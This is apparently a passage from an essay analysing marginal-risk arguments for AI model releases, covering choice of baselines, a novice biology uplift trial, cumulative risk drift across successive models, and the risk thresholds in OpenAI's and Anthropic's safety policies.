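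1. Say exactly what the threat is.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An earlier policy brief by several of the same researchers allowed open models to be compared with either closed models or older technology, and the two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of novice fraudsters can write a convincing scam email using a search engine, 38% using a closed model that refuses some requests, and 40% using an open model. The open model adds 10 percentage points over the search engine but only 2 over the closed model. Supporters of open models are likely to quote the smaller figure, and critics the larger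 one. If spam filters stop 99% of the emails, both figures matter much less.

Kapoor and colleagues found that people who disagreed about misuse had often examined different steps and made different assumptions. They also thought existing research was too thin to establish how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or bioweapons. Their conclusion described the evidence in early 2024 and did not mean the added risk was small. Models have since become far more capable. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

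The case for measuring marginal risk is that a developer should answer for what it changes. If a novice could get equally good instructions from a library, withholding a model would protect nobody and would deprive students and doctors of something useful. Judging the model by everything its users might do would also blame the developer for crimes those users would have committed anyway.

### A control group as the baseline

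A randomised trial can measure this kind of difference directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices doing laboratory work in dual-use biology, which has both medical and military applications. Some could use large language models, while the control group had only the internet and served as the baseline.

In the trial, 5.2% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. This is striking because the leading models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The trial was unusually careful. Hong and colleagues registered it in advance, fixed their analysis before they learned who had been in which group, and had independent judges assess the results. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants, were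 short, or both.

However, so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of language models from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. A gain of 6 points would nearly double the control group's success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group.

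The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025, so we can't infer from it how much a newer model would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist. It didn't measure how much a new model would add for criminals who already have last year's, which is what a developer needs to know. Measuring this would require giving the control group last year's model, and the difference would probably be smaller.

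### Five small increases

Comparing each new model only with the last one can hide a large total increase in risk when there are many models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a deadly attack in any given year is 1%, and that developers may release a model if it adds no more than 3 percentage points to the risk at the time. If five models follow and each adds 2 points, all five may be released, and the yearly risk rises to 11%.

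| Model | Risk before release | Risk after release | Increase from the latest level | Increase from the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 9% | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every model passes, yet the yearly risk of an attack rises from 1% to 11%. This raises the chance of at least one attack in a ten-year period from about 10% to about 69%. The drift could happen even if everyone remembered the original 1%, unlike the shifting baselines Pauly described among fisheries scientists.

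A fixed-date baseline would reveal the problem at the second model, which takes the risk to 4 points above the original level. But a sixth model that was merely a copy of the fifth would fail by a wide margin, because the risk would still be 10 points above the original, even though withholding the copy would make nobody safer. A company therefore needs both a fixed baseline, to notice how much danger has built up, and a moving one, to predict what a single release will do.

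### OpenAI and the tools of 2021

OpenAI uses both. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could help cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company was still applying the framework to Astra in September 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a new version was coming.

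In the 2025 text, OpenAI still measures biological assistance against the tools of 2021. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to those tools. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so this baseline is close to what a novice could do without a chatbot. A new model can therefore reach "High" even if last year's model could have given the same help, which avoids the loophole in the five-model example.

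A 2021 baseline will become harder to use over time. Researchers can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021, because search engines and websites have changed and many people have already learned from chatbots. The baseline also leaves out improvements in defence. If companies that make DNA to order became much better at spotting dangerous requests, the world might be safer than in 2021 even though novices had more help.

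OpenAI doesn't use a fixed baseline date for every threshold. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyber operations, and the framework gives no year for "existing". Someone could argue that once one model has removed a bottleneck, the next model doesn't reach "High" because that bottleneck no longer exists. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this reading, which a fixed date would have ruled out.

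What happens after a model crosses a threshold depends partly on rivals. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
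- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition is weaker than it may appear. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could cut its own figure to 60% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk therefore has to provide most of the restraint. If every attacker would use the rival's model, the cut might make little difference, but some attackers wouldn't know about the rival or would find its model less useful. The framework also doesn't say whether to measure the increase in risk from the latest change or from an earlier date. If it is measured from the latest change, a series of small changes could each pass, as the five models did.

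### Anthropic and its lead over competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. This limited the absolute risk from its own models, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that limit with weaker unilateral commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main reason was a collective action problem, in which less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and others didn't.

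Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps this approach. In two situations, the company promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its precautions at least match theirs. Neither promise covers what seems to be the most dangerous case, a careless competitor close behind. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise only to consider pausing.

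Its policy also includes fixed baselines. The table compares them with OpenAI's.

| Question | OpenAI's baseline | Anthropic's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model help novices make known biological weapons? | Tools available in 2021 | No year given |
| Does it help experts make new ones? | No year given | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Does it speed up AI research? | OpenAI's researchers, and the pace of progress, in 2024 | The pace of progress without significant help from AI |

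Anthropic clarified the last of its baselines in July. Suppose AI progress has been running at 10 units a year and would now have slowed to 4 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. Progress is more than twice what it would be without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", because there could be a strong argument that progress would continue at the same pace. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing it. A model that could replace the whole research staff would meet another part of the threshold.

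Anthropic sets some limits on its own use of marginal risk arguments. It defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the absolute risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument, it must describe how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the chief executive can't approve that decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small, which is especially useful because readers would then see both.

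The argument depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". A competitor's model is unavoidable for Anthropic only if Anthropic's own behaviour doesn't affect whether the competitor builds it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field. If Anthropic's new model leads a rival to release its own sooner, the comparison should count some of the risk from the rival's model as Anthropic's.

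Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also uses a much larger comparison, between the world with Anthropic and the world without it. He hoped that the company could make the overall risk from AI lower. He argues that its responsible practices spread because other companies compete for the same staff, and says that when recruits told the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, those companies became more interested in its practices. This is plausible, but it is an executive's account of his own company, and nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. The comparison is also little help in judging any one release, because a company could make the world safer on balance and still release a model that it should have withheld.

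Anthropic has sometimes slowed down anyway. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei described the six-week training delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger.

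### When nobody's share adds up to the total

Responsibility is easy to assign in the five-model example because each developer added 2 points, and together they account for the whole increase. The rule fails only because it limits each developer's increase and not the total.

Responsibility is harder to assign when models can replace one another. Suppose two companies are about to release equally capable models, and either model alone would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 11%. Releasing both would also raise it to 11%, because an attacker needs only one. Each company can use the arms trader's excuse that its rival will release a model anyway, so its own adds no risk. Both marginal risks are then counted as zero, even though the two releases together raise the risk by 10 percentage points.

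A company acting alone may have no good solution to this problem. If it withholds its model, it loses customers and the risk still rises to 11%. An outside body could require both companies to wait or add safeguards, and it could compare the resulting risk with the original 1%. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its safety recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

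Such a body would still have to divide whatever risk it allowed among developers. If it set the limit at 5%, the first two models in the table would use up the allowance. The third developer could fairly complain that its model was no more dangerous than the first two, and that the regulator should make those developers improve their safeguards before turning it away.
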